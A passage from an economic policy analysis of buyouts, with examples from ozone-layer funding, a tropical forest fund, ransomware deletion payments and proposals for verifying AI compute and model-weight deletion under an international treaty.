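A cut-off date would do little to stop new developers from acquiring the capability. If the government pays only developers that had it by January, a rival that reaches it in June gets nothing but still has customers to serve. The rival probably began work on its model before January, so excluding it does little to discourage the investment. Moving the date to June would bring the rival into the deal, but would also give the next developer time to qualify. Negotiations may also take longer than the gap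 between one developer and the next. Ukraine and its partners needed about two years to agree on the strategic warheads, and several AI developers could acquire the capability in that much time.

The payer would also have to define what a developer must have had by the date to qualify. A finished model is easier to verify than a plan to train one, but a developer that expects a buyout could rush to finish training a model in time. Fishing agencies begin by registering boats and their catches, and an AI buyout would also need records that predate any talk of payment. If the definition instead covered whichever models were most capable at the time, each new generation would create new claims that the payer had already promised to pay.

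A lead of only months may still justify a smaller deal. If the leading developer earns 5 a year from the capability, but only while it is ahead, a six-month lead is worth about 2.5 to it. If the delay is worth about 5 to the government, a price between the two would suit both, especially if the government could use the time to prepare defences. The developer would ask for more if pausing meant losing customers or staff permanently.

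The payer needs to know where the developer's resources go after a buyout. A fishing boat that is bought out of one fishery but not scrapped can move to another. Similarly, the chips and researchers from an abandoned AI project can go to a rival, which may then catch up sooner than it would have without the buyout.

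## Paying over time, deposits and repayment clauses

If the payer spreads the 75 over many years, the holder always has a next payment to lose. This keeps the holder from resuming only if, at every date, it would lose more than it would gain by doing so. A schedule can meet this condition at signing but fail it later, once most of the money has been paid.

### The price of 75 as 7.5 a year

At a discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 7.5 at the start of every year, forever, is worth 7.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 75. The payer can therefore offer the same price as a yearly sum, and the holder gets 7.5 for each year it refrains from the practice, instead of the 5 it would earn from it.

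Suppose the holder resumes in secret. It collects 12.5 a year, 7.5 from the payer and 5 from the practice, until the payer finds out and stops paying. After that it has only the 5. Compared with staying stopped, it has gained 5 a year for good, which is worth 50, and lost 7.5 a year from the date of discovery onwards. If the detection lag is L years, that loss is worth 75 × 0.9^L today. Staying stopped is the better choice if

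75 × 0.9^L ≥ 50

or, dividing by 75, if 0.9^L is at least two thirds. After three years 0.9^L is 0.729, and after four it is 0.656. The deal therefore survives a detection lag of three years and fails at four. With a three-year lag, resuming is worth 70.3 to the holder, less than the 75 it gets by complying, and with a four-year lag it is worth 75.8.

A larger yearly payment, unlike a larger single sum, gives the holder more reason to stay stopped:

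| Yearly payment | Same price as a single sum | Longest lag the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 1 year |
| 7.5 | 75 | 3 years |
| 9 | 90 | 5 years |

These figures leave out the restart cost. If restarting costs 10, the deal at 7.5 a year survives a lag of five years. If restarting is free but the payer can shut the practice down as soon as it discovers the restart, the deal survives a lag of eight years. But a payer that spends a year arguing over ambiguous evidence before it stops paying in effect adds a year to the lag.

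### The payer has to be believed every year

Yearly payments reduce what the payer can lose. If the holder cheats for three years before anyone notices, the payer loses about 20 instead of 75. But the holder then depends on every future government or board to keep paying as promised.

While the holder can restart cheaply, the payer has good reason to keep paying, since 7.5 a year saves it 10. That reason weakens as the holder dismantles more, because restarting then costs more and the payer can cut the yearly sum without prompting a restart. If restarting costs 10, a little over 4 a year would be enough to keep the holder stopped. Yearly payments therefore suit restraint that the holder can end at any time. A holder that scraps something permanently needs to be paid at about the time it does so, as Ukraine was when it exchanged warheads for reactor fuel month by month.

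Doubt about the payer also makes the holder less reliable. Suppose the holder thinks that each year there is a one in ten chance that a new government will end the payments for good, in which case it can resume openly. Until then, the payments it risks by cheating count for less, because some of them might never have come anyway. Next year's payment is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this year's, and 0.81^L stays above two thirds only for a lag of one year. When the holder was sure of its money, the same deal held for a lag of up to three years.

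Smaller steps limit what either side can lose at one time, and they may also help the two sides reach a deal. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies games in which players can promise each other money before they act, with the amount depending on what everyone does. A single round of unlimited promises can make the outcome worse. In the paper's version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the best joint result is that the first swerves while the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if the first swerves and the second goes straight. The first driver would then lose so much by swerving that he is certain to go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets nothing, and the promised money is never paid.

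Geffner and colleagues then let the players promise only small amounts in each round, and continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, two players start with nothing and could move together to a result worth 10 to the first and −3 to the second. The first player promises 1 at a time for six rounds, which leaves 4 for herself and 3 for the other. If either player departs from the plan, both go back to the starting result, and a single promise of 1 is too small to make that fallback unworkable. Geffner and colleagues prove that a protocol of this kind can reach the best joint result in almost any finite game, if everyone gains compared with the starting point. They compare it to disarmament in stages. But their players cannot break a promise, so the proof supports negotiating in small steps more than it supports trusting someone to send next year's money.

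### Trust accounts, deposits and repayment clauses

A payer can reassure the holder about next year's payment by giving the money to a trustee now. The trustee releases it on a schedule, so a later government cannot save money by missing a payment.

Someone still has to decide whether the holder has complied. If the payer can block each release, the account adds little to the payer's promise. If the holder controls the decision, as Ecuador nearly did through its casting vote on the Yasuní committee, the payer can no longer withhold the money. The contract also has to specify who gets the money after a breach. If it goes back to the payer, the payer can profit by falsely alleging a breach. If it goes to an unrelated cause, neither side gains from a false accusation. The protocol of Geffner and colleagues likewise lets players pledge money to nobody.

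A trust account also ties up a lot of capital. An account that earns 5% a year must hold 157.5 to pay 7.5 every year forever, starting now. The payer may eventually get the capital back, but cannot spend it on anything else in the meantime.

With a deposit, the money at risk belongs to the holder. Suppose the payer gives the holder 75, and the holder immediately deposits it all with a trustee, who pays the holder interest and keeps the deposit if the holder resumes. The holder's position is then almost the same as with 7.5 a year, and the deal can withstand the same lag in detection. The deposit can be smaller if the payer can detect resumption quickly, but it needs to be at least 50 if detection is immediate and about 69 if it takes three years. The holder no longer has to worry that the payer will forget a payment, but it could lose the deposit if an inspector wrongly concludes that it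 has resumed. Returning the deposit on a fixed date would remove the deterrent from that date on.

Under a repayment clause, the holder keeps the money but promises to return it if the holder resumes. The payer then has to collect from a party that has just broken its promise. If the payer can recover only half of the 75, the holder risks 37.5 to gain 50, so the clause fails to deter it even when the payer discovers the breach at once. To deter the holder, the payer must be able to recover at least two thirds.

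A company may have spent the money or distributed it to shareholders by the time the payer claims it back, and if the company is insolvent, the payer has to share what is left with the other creditors. Recovering money from a state is difficult because foreign courts can seldom seize a government's property, and its own courts may not order it to pay. Donors holding Yasuní certificates would have faced the same difficulty once the fund had spent their money.

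| Device | Whose promise it secures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instalments | The holder's | The payer stops paying, or the holder resumes near the end |
| Trust account | The payer's | The two sides disagree about whether the holder has complied |
| Deposit | The holder's | The holder cannot raise the money or fears a false accusation |
| Repayment clause | The holder's, if the payer can collect | The holder is insolvent or a state |

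A payer can put the whole price into a trust account and have the trustee release it in instalments. This secures the payer's promise to pay, because the money is already set aside, and the holder's promise to give up the capability or practice, because the trustee can withhold later instalments if the holder breaks it.

### When the holder can see the last instalment coming

Few payers would agree to pay for ever. Suppose the payer in the example offers ten equal instalments instead. Each must be about 11.5 for the ten to be worth 75 together. When five instalments remain, those five are worth about 47. Resuming is worth 50, so the holder does better to restart then, even if the payer notices at once and never pays again. By that point the payer has spent 47 on a five-year pause that saved it 41.

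Holding back a larger final instalment delays the problem until the day after the holder receives it. A fixed term can work if the restart cost rises in the meantime, as machines rust and staff find other jobs. At every date, the remaining payments plus the restart cost must be worth at least 50, so once the payments end, the restart cost alone must be at least 50. In AI, the restart cost may well fall because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that gave up a capability could probably rebuild it more cheaply ten years later.

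After the last payment under one agreement, a holder still has a reason not to resume if it expects another agreement with the same payer and expects to lose it by resuming. The payer also has a reason to pay in full if it wants the holder to sign again. This works best if neither side knows which agreement will be the last. Otherwise, the holder's reason not to resume disappears at the end of that agreement.

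### The Multilateral Fund and China's CFC plants

Industrial countries have paid developing ones in this way for more than thirty years under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty gave developing countries until 2010 to stop making and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries cover much of the cost. An Executive Committee with equal numbers of members from donor and recipient countries decides what to pay.

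In 1999 the committee agreed to give China $150 million to close its entire CFC industry. China accepted a production limit that fell each year, and the money came in yearly portions over about a decade. Before the committee released the next portion, auditors checked what the factories had produced. China stopped making CFCs for ordinary uses in mid-2007, two and a half years early. In 2010 the Multilateral Fund reported that it had changed its production agreements with China and India to let them make some CFCs for asthma inhalers.

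The Fund's agreements commonly deduct funding for each tonne by which a country exceeds its limit. This gives the committee a response to a small breach. A threat to cancel a ten-year programme because one factory made 50 tonnes too many would be hard to believe, but donors could plausibly pay somewhat less. To deter a government, the deduction has to exceed what the extra tonne is worth to that government. The committee can only deduct from money it has not yet paid.

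Many factories had replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage the ozone layer less but which the protocol also phases out. In 2011 the committee granted China a further $265 million to cut its HCFC emissions by 2015, according to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China again accepted yearly limits, this time on consumption.

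A third deal, in 2013, offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030 (ACHR News, *Agreement will eliminate China's production of HCFCs*, 2013). China also agreed to retire idle factories, which it could otherwise have restarted cheaply. Under the treaty schedule set out by UNEP (2013), the UN's environment agency, developing countries had to cut HCFC production and consumption by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025. At each step, the committee can compare a country's conduct with its promise while there is still money to withhold.

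Repeated dealings also have a drawback, because a firm can be paid to give up one chemical and later paid to give up its replacement. Many firms replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol later agreed to phase down HFCs too. Under the funding rules that UNEP describes in a recent report, firms that had already converted to HFCs are eligible for money again. The first conversion did help the ozone layer, so this is a milder problem than paying twice to end the same harm.

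### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, breaks down slowly, and its concentration in the air had been falling steadily. In May 2018 a team led by scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012, and calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Old refrigerators and foam also leak the gas, but those leaks would not explain such a rise. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, most likely in eastern Asia.

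Two monitoring stations were close enough to narrow this down, one on South Korea's Jeju island and one on Japan's Hateruma island. Both recorded peaks of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. A second team combined the measurements with models of how the air had moved, and in 2019 traced around half of the global increase, perhaps more, to eastern China. Most of that share came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

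Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, and several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to roughly their pre-2013 level.

The new production seems to have come from small illegal producers, who would have gained nothing from the Fund by obeying the law. It began within a few years of the last CFC instalment, when a holder would have least to lose, but there is little sign that China's government, which had signed the agreement, wanted the industry back. The money went to a government that then had to control other people, as it did when Spain was paid to give up a slave trade that flourished in Cuba.

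The payment terms also cannot explain much of the later fall in emissions, because the committee had no CFC instalments left to withhold. China was still receiving HCFC money and may have feared for its next agreement, but public exposure and damage to its compliance record would have given it a reason to act anyway. The evidence does not separate these motives. The timing suggests that discovery mattered a great deal, since emissions continued unnoticed for roughly five years and then dropped within about a year of the first report. A five-year lag would also have been too long for the deal at 7.5 a year.

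### Yearly payments for standing forest

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Brazil launched at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, uses yearly payments to reward countries for preserving their tropical forest. The Government of Brazil's *Tropical Forest Finance Facility (TFFF)* (2024), an early concept note, proposed to compensate countries fully for this.

Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) explains that Brazil's forest conservation fund would pay a country about $4 a year, adjusted for inflation, for each hectare of standing forest shown by satellite. To qualify, the country must have lost an average of no more than 0.5% of its forest a year over the previous three years. Garo Batmanian, who coordinates the fund, told Semafor (*Brazil launches forest conservation fund at COP30*, 2025) that earlier programmes paid for avoided emissions, so a country that reduced deforestation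 then earned less. Paying for each standing hectare removes that problem and much of a country's reason to overstate its baseline deforestation.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COP30*, a country loses the payment on 100 hectares for each hectare cleared while its deforestation rate is below 0.3%, and the payment on 200 hectares when the rate is between 0.3% and 0.5%. For each hectare degraded by fire, it loses the payment on 35. Plant-for-the-Planet, a foundation that tracks which countries would qualify, puts these deductions at $400, $800 and $140.

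For example, a country with 10 million hectares of forest would receive $40 million a year if it cleared none. It would lose $4 million of that if it cleared 10,000 hectares (0.1%), and almost $12 million if it cleared just under 0.3%. If the higher deduction applied to every cleared hectare, it would lose the whole $40 million by clearing 0.5%.

Frederic Hache of the EU Green Finance Observatory, a think tank, told Carbon Brief that $4 a hectare was far too little to compete with crops for export. That comparison understates a government's incentive to prevent clearing, because it would lose $400 or more in deductions for each additional hectare cleared. But the farmer who clears the land doesn't pay the deduction, so the government has to use laws, patrols or payments to change what the farmer does.

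The incentive against large-scale clearing is also weaker, because a country cannot lose more than its whole payment. Suppose the same country clears a million hectares in one year and then stops. Its three-year average would disqualify it from payment for three years. It would then be paid for the remaining nine million hectares. At a discount factor of 0.9, this costs it about $138 million, or $138 for each hectare cleared. A country whose deforestation is already well above 0.5% loses no payment this year by clearing more, though doing so delays when it could qualify.

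### Who can rely on the TFFF's money

Brazil wanted to raise $25 billion from sponsors, mainly governments, for a fund that would use it to attract another $100 billion from private investors. The fund would invest the money and pay forest countries out of the returns. Human Rights Watch, in *Hope for World’s Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026), welcomes that the payments would not depend on yearly aid budgets. Once sponsors have paid in their capital, a single parliament can no longer stop the payments by voting against next year's aid. The World Bank acts as trustee, as COP30 announced in *The World Bank Confirmed as Trustee and Interim Host*.

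The forest countries, however, are paid last, after the private investors and then the interest to the sponsors, according to Carbon Brief. Vista Analyse (2025), a Norwegian consultancy, gives the expected return as 7.6%, which on $125 billion would be $9.5 billion a year. Paying $4 per hectare on a billion hectares would take $4 billion of that. If too little is left after the investors and sponsors are paid, the payment per hectare falls. The deduction for each cleared hectare equals the payment on 100 hectares, so it falls too, and a bad year in the bond market would therefore make it cheaper to clear forest.

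The fund will probably start small. With $10 billion from sponsors and private money in the same ratio, it would have $50 billion to invest. If every eligible country joined and returns were as planned, it could pay about $1.60 a hectare, with a basic deduction of $160.

By 15 November 2026 the pledges had reached about $8.3 billion, according to Exame's *Canadá promete até US$ 400 milhões ao TFFF* (2026). Norway had offered $3 billion, and Jornal do Commercio's *COP31* (2026) lists $1 billion each from Brazil and Indonesia, €1 billion from Germany and smaller sums from France, Britain and the Netherlands, among others. Canada had just pledged up to $400 million, without saying whether this would be capital, a loan or a guarantee. Brazil and Indonesia would also be paid for their own forests, but the deductions apply to those payments and not to their capital, so their contributions are not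 deposits in the sense used above.

Very little of this money is certain. *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, from Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, lists four conditions on Norway's loan: sponsors must mobilize at least $10 billion by the end of 2026, Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total, the risk must be acceptable, and parliament must approve. The government has authority to sign once the conditions are met, but must then return to parliament for the budget. Development Today's *Norwegian U-turn on authorisation of loan for Brazil’s tropical forest fund* reported on the dispute over that authority, in which the minority government relied on four other parties. Norway would also pay out the loan gradually until 2035, so the forest countries have to trust several future parliaments as well as the current one.

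The 20% limit makes the gap larger than the missing $1.7 billion suggests. Sponsors other than Norway have pledged about $5.3 billion. If the limit is applied strictly, Norway could add only about $1.3 billion to that. For Norway to lend the full $3 billion, the others would have to provide $12 billion.

Such conditions protect Norway from contributing early and then having no partners join. They also give other governments a reason to act before the end of the year, if those governments believe Norway will keep to the conditions.

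The institutions are not finished either. The interim board adopted a charter in July 2026, but as of September it still had to prepare the operations manual (TFFF, 2026), so the rules for payments could change. Exame reported in November that the investment fund still had to be set up in Luxembourg and open a bank account, both planned for December. Human Rights Watch expected the first payments to forest countries in 2027.

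If pledges are still short of $10 billion on 31 December, Norway can withhold the largest loan or extend its own deadline. Ecuador kept its offer open after donors missed the deadline in 2011, and the donors did not act any faster afterwards.

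## Verifying that a capability is gone and stays gone

A five-year detection lag, like the one with CFC-11, ruins a deal if the holder can restart for next to nothing, but matters much less if restarting costs most of what the practice is worth. A payer that fears a secret restart can therefore spend its money on monitoring the holder or on dismantling the capability more thoroughly.

### How restart cost replaces monitoring

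If the payer in the running example has paid the whole 75 at once, a holder that restarts the practice collects 5 a year until the payer discovers it and shuts it down. If that takes L years, the income is worth 50 × (1 − 0.9^L), and restarting is profitable only if this exceeds the restart cost.

| Restart cost | Longest detection lag that still deters the holder |
|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 1 year |
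| 10 | 2 years |
| 20 | 4 years |
| 30 | 8 years |
| 40 | 15 years |
| 50 | No limit |

If extra dismantling raises the restart cost from 10 to 30, inspectors can come every eight years instead of every two. At 2 per inspection, this saves the payer about 7 in present value, so the payer could offer up to 7 more for the extra dismantling.

Verification is also easier when rebuilding takes a long time. A half-built plant does no harm, and construction is hard to hide. If rebuilding takes three years and inspectors visit every two years, they will find the site before it opens.

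A demolished plant is close to the bottom of the table. The payer can watch the demolition, and the holder cannot replace a large plant quickly or discreetly. Shutting a plant is not enough, because it can be restarted. North Korea shut its reactor without demolishing it and was making plutonium again within months. Demolishing a small plant is less reassuring than demolishing a large one, as the illegal CFC-11 producers showed.

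Someone who surrenders AI chips can buy more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the price of sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, at about $500,000. At that price, replacing 10,000 of them would cost about $310 million. Restarting is therefore expensive only for someone who gave up a large stock of chips, and only as long as they can't buy replacements for less on the black market.

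A deleted file belongs at the top of the table. If the holder has kept a copy, the restart cost is close to zero, and an inspector can't search every place a hard drive could be hidden.

Knowledge in people's heads is even harder to give up, since people can't forget at will. But knowledge mostly lowers the cost of rebuilding other things, and an engineer who knows how to train a model still needs chips to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research, so a payer could at least track where many of them work.

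### Paying criminals to delete stolen data

Criminals who steal an organisation's data often demand money to delete it, but they can take the payment and secretly keep a copy at no expense.

Change Healthcare handles about 15 billion health care transactions a year in the United States. In February 2024, intruders entered its network through a remote-access portal that required only a password, copied patients' data and locked the company's systems. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that he had decided to pay a ransom and that his overriding priority was protecting people's health information.

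A letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024) dates the payment of about $22 million to 1 March. The money went to BlackCat, which supplied ransomware to freelance hackers, called affiliates, who broke into victims' networks. Affiliates received 60–90% of each ransom, according to Krebs on Security (2024). On 3 March an affiliate called Notchy complained on a crime forum that BlackCat had kept his share, and said he still had the data. BlackCat shut down two days later. A researcher at the security firm Emsisoft called this an exit scam, meaning the group had kept its affiliates' money and disappeared.

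On 8 April a second group, RansomHub, demanded another payment for four terabytes of the data. RansomHub may have got the data from Notchy, since it too claimed that BlackCat had cheated it. A week later it published some patients' billing files and medical information. UnitedHealth Group (2024) confirmed that 22 screenshots had been on the dark web for about a week and said it knew of no further publication. According to *What We Learned*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's summary of the hearing on the attack, Witty admitted that he could not say whether the hackers had kept copies.

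PowerSchool, whose software stores records for schools, suffered a similar theft in December 2024. It paid a ransom and received a video of the hackers deleting some of the data, according to Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy. In a letter quoted by the broadcaster WPR, a Wisconsin school district passed on PowerSchool's "reasonable assurances" that no other copies existed.

In May 2025 someone began extorting individual school districts with data from the same theft. PowerSchool's chief executive wrote to customers that the company had known the hackers might not delete the data (Gulati, 2025). North Carolina's education department said that PowerSchool's assurance had proved incorrect (Cybersecurity Dive). It was unclear whether the extortionist belonged to the group PowerSchool had paid (Education Week, 2025). If someone else had obtained a copy, the original group might still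 have deleted its own.

### Why a reputation for deletion was not enough

LockBit, another ransomware group, told victims they could trust it because nobody would pay in future if it withheld decryption keys or failed to delete data. Martin quotes the extortion notes that made this argument in *LockBit held victims’ data even after receiving ransom payments to delete it*. Krebs on Security cites an estimate that LockBit had collected more than $120 million, so it had a valuable reputation to protect.

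In February 2024 British police took over LockBit's systems, and some of the data they found there belonged to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*. Krebs on Security relays a stronger claim from an agency official, that LockBit never deleted data after payment. DAC Beachcroft's *LockBit Locked down* adds that after victims paid, the group kept their data on its own servers or on file-sharing sites.

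LockBit's argument works for decryption keys. A victim that pays for a key soon finds out whether it works, and can warn others if it doesn't. But a victim that pays for deletion can't tell whether the group erased the data or stored it, so the group can keep the data without hurting its reputation as long as it publishes nothing.

A group's reputation also does little to restrain other people who have copies. Notchy had no reason to protect BlackCat's name after BlackCat cheated him. If three people have copies and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all three keep it is 73%, below the 75% a payer needs at a price of 75.

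Finally, a group cares about its reputation only while it expects more business. After police infiltrated BlackCat and seized its website in December 2023, the group may have decided that $22 million now was worth more than its future commissions. A holder that has received its last instalment is in a similar position.

These cases show that a video and a promise are poor evidence of deletion. We can't use them to estimate how often criminals delete data after payment, because buyers whose data never resurfaces don't make the news. Even when data never resurfaces, the criminals may have kept it.

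The buyer may not even know whether the seller has the data. After the police raid, LockBit threatened to publish files from Fulton County in Georgia unless it received a ransom by 29 February 2024. The county said it didn't pay, and LockBit didn't publish the files. Experts told Krebs on Security that LockBit had probably lost the data in the raid and was bluffing.

### Deleting model weights

Inspectors can watch an AI developer wipe the drives that hold a model's weights, but other copies may remain. If the model is in commercial use, there are usually copies in backups and on the machines that serve customers. A thief may also have taken a copy without the developer's knowledge, so even an honest developer may be unable to promise that no copy exists.

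A company is still a better seller than a ransomware gang because it has a known address, assets that a court can seize, and employees who can testify about where it stored the weights. These make lying riskier for the company, but they don't help inspectors find a hidden drive.

Inspectors have a better chance of catching a hidden copy in use than in storage. Serving a powerful model to millions of people takes a lot of chips, which are much harder to hide than the model file. A payer worried about large-scale use can therefore watch data centres. This doesn't help if the payer fears use by a small group or a single upload to the internet.

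It is therefore better to pay a developer not to train a dangerous model than to pay it afterwards to delete the weights. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about governments. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty concentrates on training, and they warn that controlling the use of a dangerous model that already exists would require more invasive measures.

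### What inspectors can see from outside

Under the draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips to be in a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues rate methods of finding clusters of different sizes. The table lists the methods they consider very useful to other countries, except for mandatory reporting by the owners.

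| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Very useful methods | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same, plus monitoring of the black market | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, monitoring of the black market, whistleblowers | Day 10 |
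| 100 | 4 months | The same as for 1,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, monitoring of the black market, whistleblowers | Year 2 |

The largest sites are easy to spot because of their power supply. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and the waste heat. A government could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which also uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all the smelters. A cluster of 1,000 chips is much harder to spot because it needs only 0.7 megawatts.

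Inspectors can find smaller clusters by comparing chip and server makers' sales records with what owners declare, then looking for the missing chips. But the records don't show where smuggled chips went, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips each.

Records of training runs have a similar limit. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and its logs account for all their working hours, inspectors can check whether any of that work was prohibited. But the logs don't cover chips in another building, and a developer could falsify the records. Inspectors therefore need to visit sites, and they need the inventory to know which ones.

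Whistleblowers can help expose projects of any size, since even a secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers. Scher and colleagues expect them to come forward because governments would adopt a treaty restricting AI only if many people were already worried about AI. A payer that buys out a single company can't assume its employees will share that worry. Employees who own shares would also lose money if they exposed a breach and the payments stopped, so the payer may have to offer them a reward for reporting it.

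The website If Anyone Builds It, which explains a version of MIRI's treaty, gives a more cautious assessment of small clusters. It describes data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, and those with 1,000 as uncertain. It says clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find. These are informed guesses by people who want such a treaty to work, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide its chips.

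Whether a hidden data centre can be found depends largely on who is looking. According to the website, intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000 chips on their own, but finding smaller ones requires the powers of domestic authorities. A government that pays its own companies can demand records and search buildings. If it pays a foreign state, it needs that state's help to find the smaller clusters, even though that state may be hiding them.

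The size of the prohibited training run also affects how often inspections are needed. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in less than two weeks, so yearly inspections would be far too infrequent. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run of 10^26 operations. A deal that covers only very large runs is therefore much easier to verify, but it leaves the holder free to train more models.

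### Verification built into chips

A chip that could reliably report its activity would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a design with a separate security processor next to the AI chip, both inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could provide evidence of the chip's past work or block prohibited work.

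Both sides would have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial security chips are rarely tested thoroughly enough for such high stakes, and that one government might suspect another of hiding a weakness in the design. The two sides could develop a new design together, or each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

They would also need to check production. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to about 10% for 100 compromised devices and 0.1% for one. Sampling could catch someone preparing a large secret training project but would rarely catch an attempt to steal a model's weights, which Aarne and Petrie say may require only one compromised device.

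None of this would cover older chips without the processor. Some current chips have security features that could support location tracking, but Scher and colleagues point out that tracking would need a software update, which owners could refuse to install. They also doubt that the chips' security would withstand an attack by a government. In late 2025 they described remote verification as at an early stage.

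If Anyone Builds It relies on a 2024 estimate that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions would take months. The website reports little progress since then. It adds that, after development, manufacturers would need more time to produce new chips, while modifying old chips would take one to two years if their locations were already known.

Until then, MIRI proposes monitoring large data centres where they are and having owners of smaller clusters move their chips into monitored facilities and use them remotely. The owners would still own their chips and could go on running existing models. Governments could pay them to take part, for example with subsidised electricity, or buy the chips outright.

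Centralising the chips makes them easier to watch, but a holder that expelled the inspectors could start training with them almost at once. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make this harder without destroying the chips, such as hosting them in a third country that could confiscate them, or fitting switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead scrapped the existing chips and the factories that make them.

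### When retraining gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose a developer deletes every copy of a model that would cost 90 to retrain, while the practice is worth 50 to the developer. At first the payer doesn't need to monitor the developer, because retraining costs more than the practice is worth. After one year retraining costs 30, and the payer can take up to eight years to detect a restart. After two years it costs 10, and the payer has to detect a restart within two years. After three years it costs about 3, and the payer has only months.

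Clusters also become harder to find as training requires fewer chips. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 two years from now and 120 four years from now, with the same training time. In the fifth year the number would drop below 100, where MIRI expects detection to become difficult. This decline also shortens the time to respond during an AI pause.

The trend is an average and could speed up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Some barriers to restarting may fall more slowly, because a developer that has lost its research team has to hire another, and better algorithms don't make a data centre quicker to build.

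The model may also lose value. If rivals have released much better models three years later, the developer may no longer be able to earn 5 a year from the old one, and would then have less reason to retrain it. The payer has more to fear if the capability stays harmful after the model is outdated, as with a model that helps people make biological weapons.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods, partly to keep the restart cost from falling. A payer that buys out one developer cannot restrict such research in the rest of the field.

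### What to pay for at once and what to pay for every year

A one-off payment is suitable for demolishing a plant, or for giving up chips if the payer can keep the holder from replacing them. The payer should destroy or guard the equipment it buys, because it may otherwise go back into use, as condemned slave ships did after the mixed courts auctioned them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments also buy broken AI chips at a discount so that nobody can repair them.

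If the holder can easily buy more chips, a one-off payment only works until the next delivery, so the payer needs to keep paying the holder to stay below an agreed number of chips. The payer also needs to keep paying if the chips stay in the holder's own monitored data centre, because the holder could expel the inspectors and use them.

Weights are better suited to a yearly payment that stops if the model turns up anywhere. The payer then doesn't have to prove who kept the copy, which would have been difficult in the PowerSchool case. The developer also has a reason to guard against theft and track down forgotten backups. But an honest developer can lose its income because of a thief, so it will ask for a higher price.

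The payer has to keep paying for a promise not to train a model again for as long as the developer has, or can hire, people who know how to do it. The payer can hand over part of the money at the start. If it could detect a restart immediately, it could pay 25 of the 75 when the developer surrenders its chips and wipes its drives, and use the other 50 to pay 5 a year. Those yearly payments would be just enough to deter a restart even if retraining became free. If detection took three years, the payer would have to keep back about 69 and could pay only 6 at the start.

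## Paying an AI company under national law

A government that pays a company in its own country has two advantages that Britain lacked when it paid Spain. It can pass a law that binds the company whether or not the company keeps its word, and either side can take the other to court. Germany used both when it paid power companies to stop burning coal.

### Germany's coal phase-out

In August 2020 Germany adopted a law to end coal-fired power by 2038 at the latest. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), the government planned yearly auctions until 2026 in which owners of hard coal plants bid for a payment to close. From 2027 it can close the remaining hard coal plants without compensation, so an owner who holds out for a better price may get nothing.

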